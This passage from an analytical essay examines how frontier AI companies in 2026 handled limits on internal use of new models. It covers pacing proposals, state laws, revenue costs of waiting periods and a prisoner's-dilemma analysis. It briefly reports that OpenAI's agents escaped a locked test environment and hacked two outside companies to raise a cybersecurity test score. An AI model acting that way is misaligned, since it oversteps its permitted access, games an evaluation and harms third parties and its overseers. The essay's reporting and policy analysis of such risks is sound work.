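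A further revision in July clarified that the threshold counts only a rise in the overall pace of AI progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back up. AI would have doubled the speed of research compared with not having it, but this wouldn't count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace doesn't show that. The change made the threshold harder to cross, but the company still announced in November that it had crossed it.

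The announcement required Anthropic to do more monitoring and accept more review, but the company did not have to stop selling or using anything, because several rivals are only months behind. Anthropic pays for the extra work, and customers lose nothing.

OpenAI's rules have set it back more, though because of cybersecurity rather than research ability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its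 latest models and a hold on its largest planned run, and mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company at first restricted internal use of Astra and ran alignment tests that could block the model before staff used it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also monitors the model's use of tools, internally and for customers, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing for customers in the first half of 2026, so the same overhead would have cost it about $480 million, or 3% of its revenue.

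### From the July letter to the White House Accord

Amodei had already called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models, including for automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking, staff of the frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, including Amodei's (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and over 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

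The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz points out that they weren't asking anyone to slow down yet, only for the means to do so later. The letter therefore doesn't limit sales or internal use, and nobody loses money by it. It is still good evidence that many people who work on automated research expect it to speed up soon and are worried about it.

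In September a document from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The companies could have applied it to sales, internal use or both. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face incident showed what a badly aligned swarm of agents might do. He hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability. He proposed three steps:

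- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which limits neither sales nor internal use and costs little. The second step could cost every frontier company money, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it would need government support to be legal.

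Amodei also wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks worse. This comes closer to the incentive claim than *When AI builds itself* did, but he was writing about commercial incentives in general and didn't single out coding.

Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the call within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips, so it would lose sales if its customers trained less, and it wouldn't get the relief that AI companies would from a race they all find dangerous. Parekh adds that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

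The White House nevertheless signed its own agreement with the industry on September 29, a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). According to a Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors may find problems with how a company uses its own models, but the deadlines don't limit the speed of research. The main cost is the auditors' fees.

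### What state laws require of internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most explicit about internal use. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments. The law does not require a company to wait after training a model before giving it to its own researchers.

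New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

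None of the three laws makes a company wait before using a new model in its own research. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that some internal practices in its Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June, found that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and on how widely the rules should apply. Scope matters because a rule that applies only when a company releases a model doesn't cover models used only by the company's own researchers.

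### November: models held back, and a waiting period

By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models were safe to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

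Keeping a model internal protects the public from people who would misuse it, but does little about the danger the S-1 describes, in which a misaligned model undermines the research it works on. Anthropic made a similar point to Axios, saying that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A company that delays or withholds a release loses revenue, while its automated research continues with the best model available.

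On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law on frontier companies: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole. Under such a law, the government could block companies from releasing models and from training or using them internally.

The speed limit applies only to internal use. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, according to the proposal as quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei chose a wait because self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations, and he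 sees no danger in that. He wants to prevent models from building their successors with no human involvement or understanding.

Anthropic also took several steps by itself, which Parekh lists:

- For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt.
- It has delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November until at least January.
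- It has paused general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, programs that detect misuse.
- It is moving over 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the release pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

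These steps may keep a new model from customers for longer than from researchers, because the researchers' wait ends after two weeks and the pause on releases has no fixed end. If the pause lasts, Anthropic will give up sales to prevent misuse, but its automated research will be delayed very little.

Other companies' leaders also called for limits. OpenAI's leadership said that companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors.

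The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Big companies can afford licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than small ones, and customers may trust a company more if a regulator has approved it. But the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company further behind could use each new model in its research immediately and catch up while the leaders waited, so the speed limit would shrink the leaders' advantage, and Anthropic would be among the companies that lost the most.

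### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Going one quarter without a new model would probably have cost the company at most that much, because its existing models would have kept attracting customers.

The loss could last longer than a quarter, though. If growth resumed at the same rate three months late, the company would take in $5.4 billion less each quarter than it otherwise would have, or $21.6 billion less over a year, until it caught up.

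A wait that applies only to internal use loses much less time, because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the last. During a 14-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so they lose 2.8 days. With a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, they lose 15 days. Over six generations of models, the total loss is about 17 days with the 14-day wait and 90 days with the 75-day wait.

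Lifland's far more detailed forecasts are similar. He estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay them by only two or three days, a figure he expects is slightly too low. All of these are medians of very wide ranges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also assumes six more generations, and calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate.

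The table converts delays into revenue by assuming that all of Anthropic's growth of $5.4 billion a quarter depends on new models, so every figure is an upper estimate.

| Measure | What it limits directly | Delay to the next product | Revenue behind, per quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | Internal use | About 3 days | $0.2 billion |
| 75-day wait | Internal use | About 15 days | $0.9 billion |
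| Six-week delay to pretraining | Training | Up to 42 days | $2.5 billion |
| No new model on sale for a quarter | Product sold | About 92 days | $5.4 billion |

The company doesn't incur the first two costs until its next model comes out late, which may be months after the wait. Until then it can sell the new model as usual, and the wait might even free some chips for customers.

Without growth, Anthropic would also lose less profit than revenue, because it could rent less computing. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, almost as much as its revenue grew. If all of that computing had served new customers, a quarter without growth would have cost only about $0.4 billion in profit. Some of it probably went to researchers, so the cost would be higher. The company would also still owe payments on its long-term chip contracts.

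Investors didn't seem worried. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after the announcement. An $83 share price values the company at $1.5 trillion, so a rise of that size is worth roughly $130 billion, far more than any cost in the table. Perhaps investors thought the delays were too short to matter, or that safer models would sell better, but one day's trading isn't enough to tell which. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once considered its closest ally.

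### Why no company will wait for long alone

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would be better off cooperating. Suppose two companies the size of Anthropic are considering a 75-day wait, which would put each $0.9 billion a quarter behind. If only one waits, it loses another 5% of its quarterly revenue, about $0.85 billion, to its rival.

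| | Rival waits | Rival doesn't wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company waits | Loses $0.9 billion | Loses $1.75 billion |
| Company doesn't wait | Gains $0.85 billion | No change |

Each company is $1.75 billion a quarter better off if it doesn't wait, whatever its rival does. Suppose each company's wait reduces the risk of disaster by an amount worth *b* to each of them. A company would wait alone only if *b* were more than $1.75 billion, but both gain from waiting together if 2*b* is more than $0.9 billion. So if *b* is between $0.45 billion and $1.75 billion, neither company waits, even though both would gain if both did.

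A law could solve this if the penalty for ignoring the wait were more than $1.75 billion a quarter. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is about $1 million. The $1.75 billion figure depends on the 5%, which is a guess, though customers did move quickly towards Codex in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic makes a safety argument for the same conclusion in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The worry is reasonable, but a company that earns $17 billion a quarter would find it convenient even if it were wrong. The argument is also weaker for short delays. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a two-week wait is unlikely to change who is ahead.

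The companies' behaviour fits this. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks on its own initiative, and Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait and a six-week delay, but neither has adopted a wait of 60 to 90 days without a law that binds its competitors.

Even with a law, outsiders would find a limit on internal use hard to check, because they can see whether a model is on sale but not whether the company's researchers are using it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show that such checks depend heavily on what the evaluators may publish.

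A US law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are no more than six to twelve months behind in most cases. He considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would cause a delay of about two months, which is shorter than the US lead Amodei describes.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead, and so will probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and would resume slowly if negotiations failed. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research to Amodei's plan to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. A cap would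 not limit sales, but most of Anthropic's computing goes to research, so a strict cap would leave the company paying for chips it could use only if it found many more customers.
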